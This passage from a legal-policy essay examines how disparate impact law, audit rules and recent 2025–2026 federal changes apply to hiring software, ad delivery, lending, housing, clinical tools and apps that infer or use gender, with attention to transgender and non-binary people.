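The marker and the applicants are the same in each row. With three categories, most of the entropy comes from uncertainty about whether someone is a man or a woman, which the marker does almost nothing to reduce. The marker therefore falls below Swisher's 10% ceiling, even though the footnote recommends the division partly so that one threshold can work for traits with different numbers of categories.

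An agency could avoid the result in the middle row by comparing each group with everyone else in turn, but the zero in the last row would remain unless the agency recognized non-binary people as a group, which the definition of sex in Executive Order 14168 does not do. Gamal is right that an agency cannot use mathematics to make that choice. Under the order's definition, a model could correctly identify every non-binary applicant and still have no measurable proxy for sex.

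## Can transgender and non-binary people prove discrimination with statistics?

Under the theory of disparate impact, a rejected applicant can compare how often an employer's software selects people like her with how often it selects everyone else. She need not prove a motive, and she does not always have to identify the proxy that led the software to reject her, which helps when nobody can work out how a model uses its inputs. The comparison is less useful for a group of only twenty applicants, because selection rates in small groups vary widely by chance. Employers also rarely know which applicants are transgender or non-binary, so the rates are hard to calculate.

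### What each side has to prove

A Title VII claim follows the three steps of the stockroom example. The applicant ties a disparity to a particular practice, the employer justifies that practice, and the applicant can still win by pointing to an equally effective, less harmful alternative that the employer refused. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) quotes the statute, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." Under Title VII, to "demonstrate" something means to persuade the court of it, so if the evidence on business necessity is evenly balanced, the employer loses.

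*The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (National Women's Law Center, 2026) points out that the Supreme Court applied the theory to sex in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). Alabama required prison guards to be at least five feet two inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which ruled out about 41% of American women and less than 1% of men. The Court accepted those national figures without a count of Alabama's applicants, partly because women who knew they were too small might never have applied.

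Under *Dothard*, transgender applicants might be able to use national survey data as evidence when one employer's records include too few transgender people. For example, if software rejects anyone whose documents show two different sex markers, applicants could cite a survey of how many transgender people have such documents.

### Does *Bostock* carry over?

*Bostock* concerned employers who fired people on purpose. Suppose 1,000 men and 980 women apply for jobs, and 20 of the women are transgender. Hiring software rejects those 20 and selects 20% of everyone else, which means 200 men and 192 women. The women's selection rate is 19.6%, or 98% of the men's. Counting the transgender women by the sex recorded at birth lowers the men's rate instead. A court will see almost no difference if it compares only men with women, but it will see selection rates of 0% and 20% if it compares transgender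 applicants with everyone else.

The argument for the broad reading starts with the wording of Title VII, which uses the same list of traits in the disparate impact provision as in the rest of the statute. A word normally has one meaning throughout a statute, so if an employer cannot single out transgender people without relying on sex, a practice that excludes them arguably has its impact "on the basis of" sex too.

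Under a narrow reading, *Bostock* protects transgender people only because an employer who singles them out takes their sex into account. A rule that penalizes everyone with a changed first name does not take sex into account, so on this reading the only remaining question is whether men or women do worse under it. Some judges already read the decision narrowly. According to Mondaq's summary of one ruling, a federal court struck out EEOC guidance on gender identity and held that *Bostock* decided only whether an employer may fire someone simply for being gay or transgender.

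The broad side can partly reply with *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). The Supreme Court let Black employees challenge a written exam even though the employer had ultimately promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones, because Title VII protects each person's opportunity. Near-equal totals for men and women are therefore not a complete defense. But the *Teal* plaintiffs compared Black candidates with white candidates, and the case does not establish that "transgender" and "not transgender" are groups a court may compare.

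The Supreme Court has not settled this question, but after *B.P.J.* the narrow reading is probably more likely to prevail there. The broad reading is most persuasive when the practice itself uses sex markers, as the document check does. Non-binary applicants face an extra obstacle because courts have not yet decided whether *Bostock* protects them.

### Two selected out of twenty

Suppose a court does accept the comparison. An employer has 2,000 applicants, and its software produces these results:

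| Applicants | Number | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio to men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Women | 980 | 196 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Non-binary people | 20 | 2 | 10% | 0.5 |

A ratio of 0.5 is far below the four-fifths line. But if the software gave every applicant the same 20% chance, the probability of selecting two or fewer of the twenty would be:

0.8²⁰ + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹ + 190 × 0.2² × 0.8¹⁸ ≈ 0.21

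Software that treated everyone alike would select two or fewer non-binary applicants about one time in five. Courts often look for a gap of around two standard deviations, and chance produces a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. Here the software selected two non-binary applicants when the expected number was four, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. Selecting one would have made the gap 1.7, so only selecting none would have reached two. If the software had instead selected 10% of the 980 women, the gap would have exceeded six standard deviations, which chance could not plausibly explain.

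The significance test rarely detects real discrimination against a group this small, but the four-fifths rule often flags fair software. Selecting three of the twenty gives a rate of 15% and a ratio of 0.75, which fails the rule, yet fair software would select three or fewer 41% of the time.

One remedy is to gather more data. If the software halves non-binary people's chances, the expected gap reaches two standard deviations at about 64 non-binary applicants, or about 6,400 applicants in total if 1% are non-binary. Even with that many, chance would keep the gap below two standard deviations about half the time. A single hospital may never receive that many applications, but a vendor could process them in a day. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday said in Mobley's lawsuit that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the period at issue.

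### Rules that leave out groups under 2%

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a large gap in selection rates may not count as adverse impact if it is based on few people and is not statistically significant. In that case, an employer or agency may look at a longer period or at results from the same procedure elsewhere.

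Under the guidelines, employers should check for adverse impact at least once a year, but only for groups that make up at least 2% of the local labor force or of the relevant workforce. The guidelines also call for records by sex and by listed racial and ethnic groups, and employers have taken "sex" to mean male and female.

New York City's rule for Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools, has a similar exclusion. An employer that screens candidates with such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates selection rates and ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor may omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must explain why and still give the category's number of applicants and selection rate.

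The city's law takes its categories from the EEO-1, an annual federal workforce report that divides employees into male and female. An auditor could voluntarily add a non-binary category. Otherwise, non-binary applicants will probably be counted only among people whose category is unknown.

An exclusion for small groups makes sense if the aim is to avoid reading meaning into noise, but a percentage is the wrong way to write it. Here is what happens when non-binary people are 1% of applicants and the software selects them at 10% instead of 20%:

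| All applicants | Non-binary applicants | Gap in standard deviations | Under a 2% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 1.1 | Excluded |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.5 | Excluded |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 7.9 | Excluded |

The evidence in the last row is overwhelming, yet the auditor may still leave out the ratio. A group of four people out of 200, however, meets the cutoff. A minimum head count of, say, 100 would filter out most of the noise without permanently excluding a group for being rare. The exclusions don't limit what a plaintiff may prove in court, but no one else has to calculate the figures for her.

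### People who are missing from the data

These calculations require knowing which applicants are non-binary. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) treats sexual orientation and gender identity as standard examples of traits that are often missing from data, unknown or impossible to measure. Most fairness tests need this information. Collecting it can be dangerous, because a leaked record can expose a person to their family or, in some countries, to the police. Job applicants also have a reason not to answer the question, since the answer goes to the employer that might discriminate.

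A statistical case weakens quickly when non-binary applicants leave the gender question blank. Suppose 20,000 people apply, 200 of them non-binary, and the software again selects 10% of non-binary people and 20% of everyone else. If all 200 identify themselves, the gap is 3.5 standard deviations. If only 50 do, and the software selected five of them, the gap is 1.8 standard deviations.

Wrong answers can distort the statistics just as much. If 0.5% of the other 19,800 applicants tick "non-binary" by accident or as a joke, they add 99 people whom the software selects at the ordinary rate. The group then appears to have 149 members and a selection rate of about 17%, which passes the four-fifths rule.

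Gender recognition software with only two labels cannot fill in the column for non-binary people. Gelman and colleagues considered a sexual orientation detector, and only 27% of the people it flagged as gay were gay. If a hiring tool selected 10% of gay applicants and 20% of others, the flagged group's selection rate would again be about 17%, and the audit would miss the discrimination. The auditor would also have labeled thousands of people gay without asking them.

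Tomasev and colleagues discuss methods that try to protect whichever group a model serves worst, without knowing who belongs to it. A developer can use these methods to build a better model, but they do little for a plaintiff, who has to show a court that a particular group did worse.

### Are algorithms easier to sue than people?

Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that disparate impact law fits algorithms well, though many scholars think it fits them badly. A model applies the same criteria to every résumé, while a manager may judge the same résumé differently depending on mood, fatigue or what else is in the pile. Language models add some randomness, but their results form stable patterns over many runs.

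Kim and Eisler think an employer's use of a scoring model helps applicants at every step of a case. Women who sued Walmart nationwide lost their class action in 2011 because the Supreme Court found no common practice behind the separate decisions of thousands of managers, whereas a scoring model is a single practice. The employer then has to explain why that model, with those features and weights, is necessary, and will struggle if its own engineers cannot interpret it. The applicant can propose dropping a feature or retraining the model, and both sides can measure the difference. None of these comparisons requires anyone to see inside the model, and Kim and Eisler note that human judgment was opaque long before software was.

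This is a good answer to Swisher's worry that a plaintiff cannot blame any single practice when a hundred inputs interact. But they go too far in saying that algorithms are always consistent. Vendors update their models and customers configure them differently, so two years of scores may come from several systems.

Being able to rerun a model could matter most to small groups, because an auditor doesn't have to wait for 64 non-binary applicants. The auditor could submit 1,000 pairs of résumés that are identical except that one in each pair lists "they/them" pronouns. If the tool selects 200 of the résumés without the pronouns and 100 of those with them, chance is not a plausible explanation, and no real person has had to disclose anything. Kim and Eisler recommend tests with invented applicants, modeled on the testers who pose as renters to catch landlords who discriminate.

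Such a test measures only the effect of the clue the auditor chose, and many non-binary people don't put pronouns on a résumé. A plaintiff would still need evidence that the practice harms actual applicants, such as a survey of how many of them list pronouns.

Few such lawsuits have succeeded, which Kim and Eisler attribute to missing information. Applicants often don't know that software screened them, and they never see how other groups fared. Besides testing, Kim and Eisler would require employers to report outcomes by protected group, in reports modeled on the EEO-1, and give regulators a right to obtain aggregate results.

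### *Mobley v. Workday*

The lawsuit against Workday supports much of their argument. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025) reports that Derek Mobley complained to the EEOC in June 2021 and sued in February 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC supported him early on, citing guidance on hiring algorithms that it later deleted. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. She reasoned that Workday's sorting and ranking of applicants amounted to a "unified policy", which was missing from the Walmart case.

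Workday has since tried to narrow the case. In January 2026, HR Dive reports, the company argued that the federal age discrimination statute protects employees but not job applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held. The judge let the applicants' claims go ahead. On June 22 she also kept the claims under California's employment discrimination law, because the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged that Workday took part in the misconduct from its California headquarters (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). On July 6 she refused to let Workday appeal the age question to the Ninth Circuit immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

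None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a company moving to dismiss a claim is arguing that the plaintiff would have no case even if every allegation were true.

The case also helps transgender and non-binary applicants less than the headlines suggest. The law firm Duane Morris lists the federal disparate impact claims as race, disability and age, so the court has not had to consider sex, or what *Bostock* means for statistical evidence. Age is also easy to prove, and few people risk much by disclosing that they are over forty.

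Another ruling, issued on June 1, 2026, may matter more to them. According to Law360, the judge held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company does not have to hand it over. A vendor can therefore work through its lawyers to run the tests Kim and Eisler have in mind and keep the results from the people suing it.

### The Justice Department's opinion

In response to a request from EEOC chair Andrea Lucas, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded on June 9, 2026, that the agency's approach to disparate impact is unconstitutional. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that New Haven, Connecticut, violated Title VII by throwing out a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. The city had feared a disparate impact suit. The Office reasons that nearly every hiring standard affects some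 group more than another, so liability for unequal results pushes employers to hire by race. In its view, the government may not pressure private companies into racial discrimination that it could not practice itself.

To avoid striking down the statute, the opinion reads disparate impact as a device for detecting likely intentional discrimination, and it tightens each step:

| Step | Under the statute's text | In the June 2026 opinion |
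|---|---|---|
| Cause | Applicant proves that a particular practice causes the disparity | Same, with supporting facts from the first complaint onward |
| Justification | Employer proves that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | A rational, convenient or helpful practice is enough, and ordinary tests are presumptively job related |
| Alternative | Applicant shows an equally effective alternative that the employer refused | Same, and a reasonably debatable cost or benefit counts against the applicant |

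The middle row would matter most for a model trained on past callbacks. The statute's text would require the hospital to persuade a court that the scores relate to billing work, but under the opinion it might only have to say that predicting whom recruiters will call is helpful. The opinion also rejects the Uniform Guidelines' demands for validation, which means studies showing that a test measures what the job needs. By the opinion's count, the Guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that compares test scores with job performance.

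The National Women's Law Center replies that disparate impact law has never punished statistical gaps alone, since workers must tie the gap to a policy and employers may justify that policy. It adds that Congress has already rejected part of the opinion's approach. The Supreme Court made workers carry the burden of persuasion on business justification in 1989, and Congress returned it to employers in 1991. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends the older standard for AI in particular. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, says any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires.

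The opinion's concern about quotas has some support in precedent. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. The opinion's remedy, which is to read "necessity" as mere usefulness, is harder to defend. A court reaches the business necessity step only after the applicant has proved more than a disparity, and Congress would hardly have made employers prove "necessity" if convenience were enough. The Office of Legal Counsel cites an 1819 case in which "necessary" could mean merely useful, but the statute uses the word "necessity", alongside a requirement that the practice relate to the particular job.

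The constitutional argument is also mainly about race. The opinion does not extend it to the age discrimination statute because age is not a "suspect class", so it does not affect Mobley's age claim. Courts review sex classifications more strictly than age but less strictly than race, which should make the argument weaker for sex. The opinion applies its three changes to all of Title VII without addressing this difference.

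Courts do not have to follow the DOJ opinion. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that it lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. In practice, workers lose help from the EEOC, which had already planned to close almost all charges based solely on disparate impact by September 30, 2025. The law firm expects the agency to send these workers a letter permitting them to sue and do nothing more. A non-binary applicant with two selections out of twenty would then have to pay for a lawyer and a statistician. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) adds that the opinion could complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for such disparities.

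### Ending the guidelines and the workforce reports

The EEOC is preparing to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. According to Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, the agency planned in its July 2026 agenda to rescind the interpretive parts through a final rule, without public comment. The rule was projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027. A separate proposal would address the duty to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its own rules in the summer. By October the EEOC had sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

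Organizational psychologists had objected in advance. *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025), a statement from their professional society, SIOP, argues that dropping the guidelines without a replacement would undermine the merit-based hiring the administration says it wants.

Rescinding the guidelines would leave Title VII's three steps in place, and Ogletree Deakins thinks courts may still treat the guidelines' validation principles as persuasive. Losing the 2% exclusion would not hurt non-binary applicants, but losing the records would, because a later analysis requires data on who applied and whom the employer selected. Ogletree Deakins advises employers to keep collecting and analyzing workforce data, but under attorney-client privilege, which also kept Workday's tests from Mobley.

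The EEOC may also stop collecting the EEO-1, which private employers with at least 100 employees use to report their workforce by job category, sex and race. On July 21, 2026, it voted two to one to propose ending the EEO-1 and several related reports. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC Votes 2-1 to Advance Proposal Rescinding EEO-1 and Related Reports* (2026), Lucas argued that making employers sort workers by race and sex raises constitutional concerns, encourages decisions based on those traits and costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, even though the agency can demand data in individual investigations. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted no, answered that the reports reveal patterns that don't show up in single complaints, and that nobody had shown the reports cause discrimination.

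Comments on the proposal closed on August 24, according to the Federal Register. Littler, another employment law firm, reports that the filing portal did not open in May as expected, leaving it unclear whether employers would ever have to file their 2025 data.

The EEO-1 covers a company's employees, not the applicants its software rejected, and it has no way to report non-binary employees. They would therefore lose little directly if it ended. But Kim and Eisler would lose the model they want to use for reports about algorithms, and New York City's audit law would refer to the categories of a discontinued federal form. The city could keep using those categories or write its own and include non-binary applicants.

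## Which rules apply to advertising, credit, housing, health care and apps?

Title VII covers only employment. When software infers a person's gender to choose an ad, assess a loan application or admit someone to an app, a different statute applies, or sometimes none. Federal agencies have been narrowing their reading of several of these laws since 2025, so a lender and a landlord who use similar software in December 2026 can face different rules.

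### How a job ad can reach mostly men

An employer can advertise a job to all adults on Facebook and still reach mostly men. Whenever there is space to show a user an ad, the platform runs an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that picks the winner:

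total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely the user is to click on the ad or take another action the advertiser wants. Suppose a warehouse bids $1 per click for an ad for forklift drivers, and the platform predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Ignoring quality, the ad is worth 3 cents for a man and 2 cents for a woman. If the best rival ad is always worth 2.5 cents, this difference of one percentage point in predicted clicks means the warehouse wins every auction for men and none for women, so only men see the ad.

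Price can also skew who sees an ad. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, an ad with a small budget will lose more of the auctions to be shown to them.

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues found both effects on Facebook as it then worked. They spent more than $8,500 on ads without targeting either gender. Identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50 reached audiences that were over 55% men at the lowest budgets and under 45% men at the highest. With equal budgets, the audience was over 75% male for a bodybuilding ad and over 90% female for a cosmetics ad, mostly because of the pictures in the ads.

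To find out whether users' reactions caused the skew, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically masculine and feminine photographs 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square. Among all U.S. users, the "masculine" squares still went to an audience that was about 60% male, compared with about 45% for the "feminine" ones. Users couldn't react to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and selected the audience itself.

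They then advertised eleven kinds of job, using five photographs for each and the same audience and bidding strategy. The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience over 90% male, and the ads for janitors reached one over 65% female. In the most extreme case, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience 85% female. Their housing ads skewed by race but hardly by gender. The figures cover only men and women. Facebook reported up to 1% of each audience as "uncategorized", and the researchers could not tell whether that group included people who had entered a custom gender.

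A woman who never saw the lumber ad would struggle to sue for disparate treatment, because the employer chose an audience of all adults. She might argue that advertising only on a platform with skewed delivery has a disparate impact, but she would first have to learn that the ad existed. The platform has the delivery data but is usually not the employer.

### The Justice Department's settlement with Meta

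In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, and settled the case at the same time. *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* called it the department's first case challenging algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint alleged that Meta's ad delivery algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics, including sex, according to the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms* page. Because Meta settled, no court decided whether skewed ad delivery breaks the law.

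Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which raises or lowers an advertiser's bids while a housing ad is running. The two sides announced agreement on the details in January 2023, in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The system compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it:

gender variance = ½ × (|eligible share of men − actual share of men| + |eligible share of women − actual share of women|)

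If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but men account for 40% of an ad's views and women for 60%, the gender variance is 10%. Meta had to keep this variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views.

Imana and colleagues point out that the formula counts views rather than people. An ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has no variance if the eligible audience is evenly split. They also ran the same ads with and without the system, which they turned on by labeling ads for other products as housing ads. Even without the system, gender variance was under 5% in 15 of 18 tests, so the system had little to correct. It made a much larger difference for race. Across all the tests, ads run with the system reached about 10% fewer people and cost about 12% more per person reached.

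Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but it seemed to do much less there. The researchers tested an ad for a hair product that they expected to go mainly to Black women. When the ad was labeled as housing, its audience was 43% to 44% Black. That share rose to between 55% and 60% when the ad was labeled as a job or credit ad, close to the result with no correction.

The formula also leaves out every view by a user whose gender Meta records as "unknown". If these users account for 1% of the eligible views and Meta shows a housing ad to none of them, the reported variance is still zero as long as the remaining views are split correctly between men and women. The settlement's targets covered only gender and race, so Meta could have met them without showing housing ads to any gay users. The targets were due to expire with the settlement on June 27, 2026.

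### A California suit over insurance ads

Samantha Liapes sued Facebook in 2020 under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which bars businesses from discriminating against customers. She alleged that Facebook had not shown her life insurance ads because of her age and gender. A trial judge dismissed her case, but the California Court of Appeal revived it on September 21, 2023, in *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Court Rules Meta Advertising Lawsuit Can Continue*, the court held that missing the ads was a real injury because she lost information about opportunities she was ready to pursue. It also held Facebook responsible for its own conduct and wrote that tools such as Lookalike Audience, which finds users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, "are not facially neutral". The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision, as Liapes's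 lawyers report in *Supreme Court of California Denies Facebook's Request to Review Liapes v. Facebook*.

Goldman, in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, calls the result shocking. He finds it implausible that anyone shops for life insurance by waiting for Facebook ads, and notes that insurers routinely charge different prices by age and gender. He also objects that the court treated choosing an audience for an ad as if it were a retail sale. His point about waiting for ads is fair for life insurance but weaker for jobs and apartments, which people often hear about without searching. The ruling only let the suit continue, so Liapes still had to prove how the ads were delivered.

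California's Unruh Act could help queer users more than federal law does. It explicitly covers sexual orientation, and its definition of sex includes gender identity, so a Californian who was not shown an ad because they are gay or transgender would not need to rely on the reasoning in *Bostock*.

### Why lenders have to guess an applicant's sex

Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking an applicant's sex. The main exception is home mortgages, for which they must collect it. The ban is meant to keep lenders from acting on an applicant's sex, but it also means that a lender checking whether its credit card model treats women fairly has to infer which applicants are women, most obviously from their first names.

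Guessing applicants' sex from their names works fairly well for measuring gaps between men and women. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, and the guesses are wrong for 5% of each. With equal numbers of applicants, the apparent rates are 59.5% and 50.5%, so the measured gap is nine points instead of ten. Names cannot identify non-binary applicants, so this method would not detect even a ban on lending to them.

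*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders test for discrimination. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for this testing. Interviewees credited this mainly to federal examiners, who inspect lenders routinely, whereas the EEOC mostly waits for complaints. If a model produces an unjustified gap, the team usually removes one input at a time and retrains the model, hoping to find a version that predicts almost as well with a smaller gap.

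Lenders have mostly tested only for race and sex discrimination. One engineer said that firms were "not very interested" in testing for other protected traits because regulators were satisfied with what the firms already did. Testing for discrimination based on sexual orientation or gender identity would be even harder because lenders have less data on those traits.

Mortgage records partly solve this problem because they show the sex of both borrowers. Quinn (2023), in *Justice Alito's Laundry List*, cites a study in which lenders were 73% more likely to deny mortgages to same-sex borrowers, and infers that discrimination is probably involved. The method can't identify transgender applicants or gay people who apply alone, and it would count two sisters buying a house together as a couple.

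A model that leaves out sex can still be unfair. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of about 80,000 loans, found that a model without gender overestimated the risk of lending to women. Suppose women with a certain credit file default 8% of the time and men with the same file 12%. If there are equal numbers of each, a model that doesn't use sex predicts 10% for all of them, and a lender that rejects anyone above 9% turns away the women even though their actual risk is below its limit. Adding sex would correct the estimate, but the lender would then be treating individual men worse because of an average for men. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of reasoning for pensions in *Manhart*.

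### Credit rules in December 2026

Until this year, Regulation B recognized disparate impact under the name "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rule, published an amendment on April 22, 2026 that removed the test, effective July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its own supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intent instead.

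The bureau reasons that "on the basis of" sex refers to why a lender acted and not to the effects, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) explains. The argument has some force because the Supreme Court, in accepting disparate impact for housing in 2015, relied partly on a ban on making a home "otherwise unavailable", and the credit statute has no such phrase. But the version of Regulation B first published in 1977 said that Congress had intended an effects test, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* cites fifty years of consistent authority supporting that view. Black and colleagues also note that courts have consistently found that the statute itself covers disparate impact.

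The Supreme Court has never decided whether disparate impact claims are allowed in credit cases, and since 2024 judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A rejected borrower can therefore still bring such a claim, but it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The people Black and colleagues interviewed feared examiners more than lawsuits, so lenders may now have less reason to run the tests described in that study.

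The bureau has also reversed itself on sexual orientation and gender identity. In 2021 it adopted *Bostock*'s reasoning for credit, but it withdrew that interpretation in May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute's wording has not changed, and a useful precedent, *Rosa v. Park West Bank & Trust Co.* (2000), predates *Bostock*. Lucas Rosa, whom the court described as a biological male, asked for a loan application while wearing feminine clothing, and a bank employee refused to provide one until Rosa went home and changed. The First Circuit let the claim go ahead because the bank might have treated a woman in masculine clothing differently. A lender whose identity check rejected a selfie from someone like Rosa for not matching the "M" on a license could face a similar argument, though it would say it was looking for fraud.

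### Housing rules in December 2026

Disparate impact is more secure in housing than in credit because the 2015 ruling binds every court. On January 14, 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in the Federal Register to remove its own disparate impact rules. HUD said that courts, "not a Federal agency", should interpret this kind of liability, according to NCSHA, an association of state housing agencies. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. If HUD removes the rules, tenants could still sue, but judges would have to work out the details of such claims from earlier cases. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports that HUD has also told its staff to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination.

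Suppose a landlord's screening software rejects Tess, a transgender woman, because most of her credit history is under her former name. She can sue on the theory that the software's rule has an unjustified effect on transgender people, but she would have to persuade a court that the Fair Housing Act protects them. HUD is unlikely to take up her complaint.

The Supreme Court has not decided that question. In 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to apply *Bostock* to housing, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On April 28, 2026, HUD proposed to delete "gender" and "gender identity" from the rules for its own programs, according to the Federal Register. HUD also tried to cut off money for local enforcement against discrimination based on traits such as sexual orientation. Sixteen states and the District of Columbia sued over the cuts and later agreed to drop the case, according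 to Law360's *States Drop Suit Over HUD's Fair Housing Funding Changes*.

Quinn thinks *Bostock* should carry over to the Fair Housing Act because the act resembles Title VII in wording and purpose, and courts often read the two together. Only Title VII expressly covers employers with mixed motives, which he discusses as a possible obstacle, but this should not matter much because *Bostock* relied on the words "because of" sex. By 2023, however, he could find little successful litigation. In one of his examples, the court merely assumed the act covered sexual orientation before dismissing a straight man's claim against his landlord.

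State law may give tenants and borrowers a stronger basis for claims. The credit rule leaves state disparate impact laws unchanged, according to the KPMG alert. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections in housing and lending remain enforceable (NFHA, 2026).

### Software that helps doctors decide

In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule on software and other tools that help clinicians make decisions. It applies Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act to hospitals, doctors and insurers, and covers artificial intelligence, as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains. The rule is section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and it has three parts:

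- A provider must not discriminate through such a tool on the basis of sex, race, color, national origin, age or disability.
- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that "measure" one of those traits.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The duties took effect on May 1, 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025). The wording was still in force in February 2026, when a copy of *45 CFR 92.210* was last checked for updates.

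Kidney function shows why a sex field matters. Muscles produce a waste product called creatinine, which healthy kidneys remove from the blood, and a standard formula from 2021 estimates kidney function from a patient's creatinine, age and sex. For a 50-year-old with 1.2 milligrams of creatinine per deciliter of blood, it gives:

| Sex entered | Estimated kidney function | Above 60? |
|---|---|---|
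| Male | About 74 | Yes |
| Female | About 55 | No |

A result that stays below 60 for three months usually means chronic kidney disease. If Leo, a transgender man, has this blood result, his diagnosis may depend on which sex his record shows. Testosterone can add muscle, so after several years of treatment the female formula may make his kidneys look worse than they are. The male formula may be wrong too. Under the rule, his hospital has to notice that the tool uses sex and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk, perhaps by ordering a second test that depends less on muscle. The hospital can keep using the formula, which is more accurate for most patients because it includes sex.

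The duty to identify tools is less helpful when a tool has no sex field. Swisher notes that the department declined to address proxy discrimination explicitly, even though the best-known problem involved a proxy. A widely used algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores because it used past health care spending to estimate need. Spending does not "measure" race, so a hospital might reasonably conclude that it had no duty to identify that tool. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but a patient would have to discover the problem without the hospital's help.

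A federal court in Mississippi struck out the gender identity provisions of the larger 2024 rule but left section 92.210 in place, so "sex" remains on that section's list. Leo could therefore still complain under that section that a sex field led to a wrong diagnosis. The department might answer that "female" is his correct sex under its current policy. That would not settle whether the hospital made reasonable efforts, because a tool can use the "correct" sex and still misjudge a patient who takes hormones.

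### Apps that match or admit people by gender

Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on public accommodations, does not ban sex discrimination because, as Quinn notes, sex is not on its list of protected traits. *Bostock* does not change this, because its reasoning depends on a law that already bans sex discrimination. As of December 2026, if a dating or social app turns away a customer because of gender, the customer generally has to rely on state law.

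Several suits have tested how far state laws go:

- eHarmony, a dating site that matched only men with women, settled a gay man's complaint under New Jersey law in 2008 by agreeing to start a service for same-sex matches.
- Roommate.com required users to state their sex and sexual orientation and used the answers to match them. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the site because neither the Fair Housing Act nor California's housing law covers the choice of a roommate.
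- In late 2025, male drivers in California sued Uber and Lyft under the Unruh Act over features that let women ask for women drivers. Lyft's version also includes non-binary riders and drivers.

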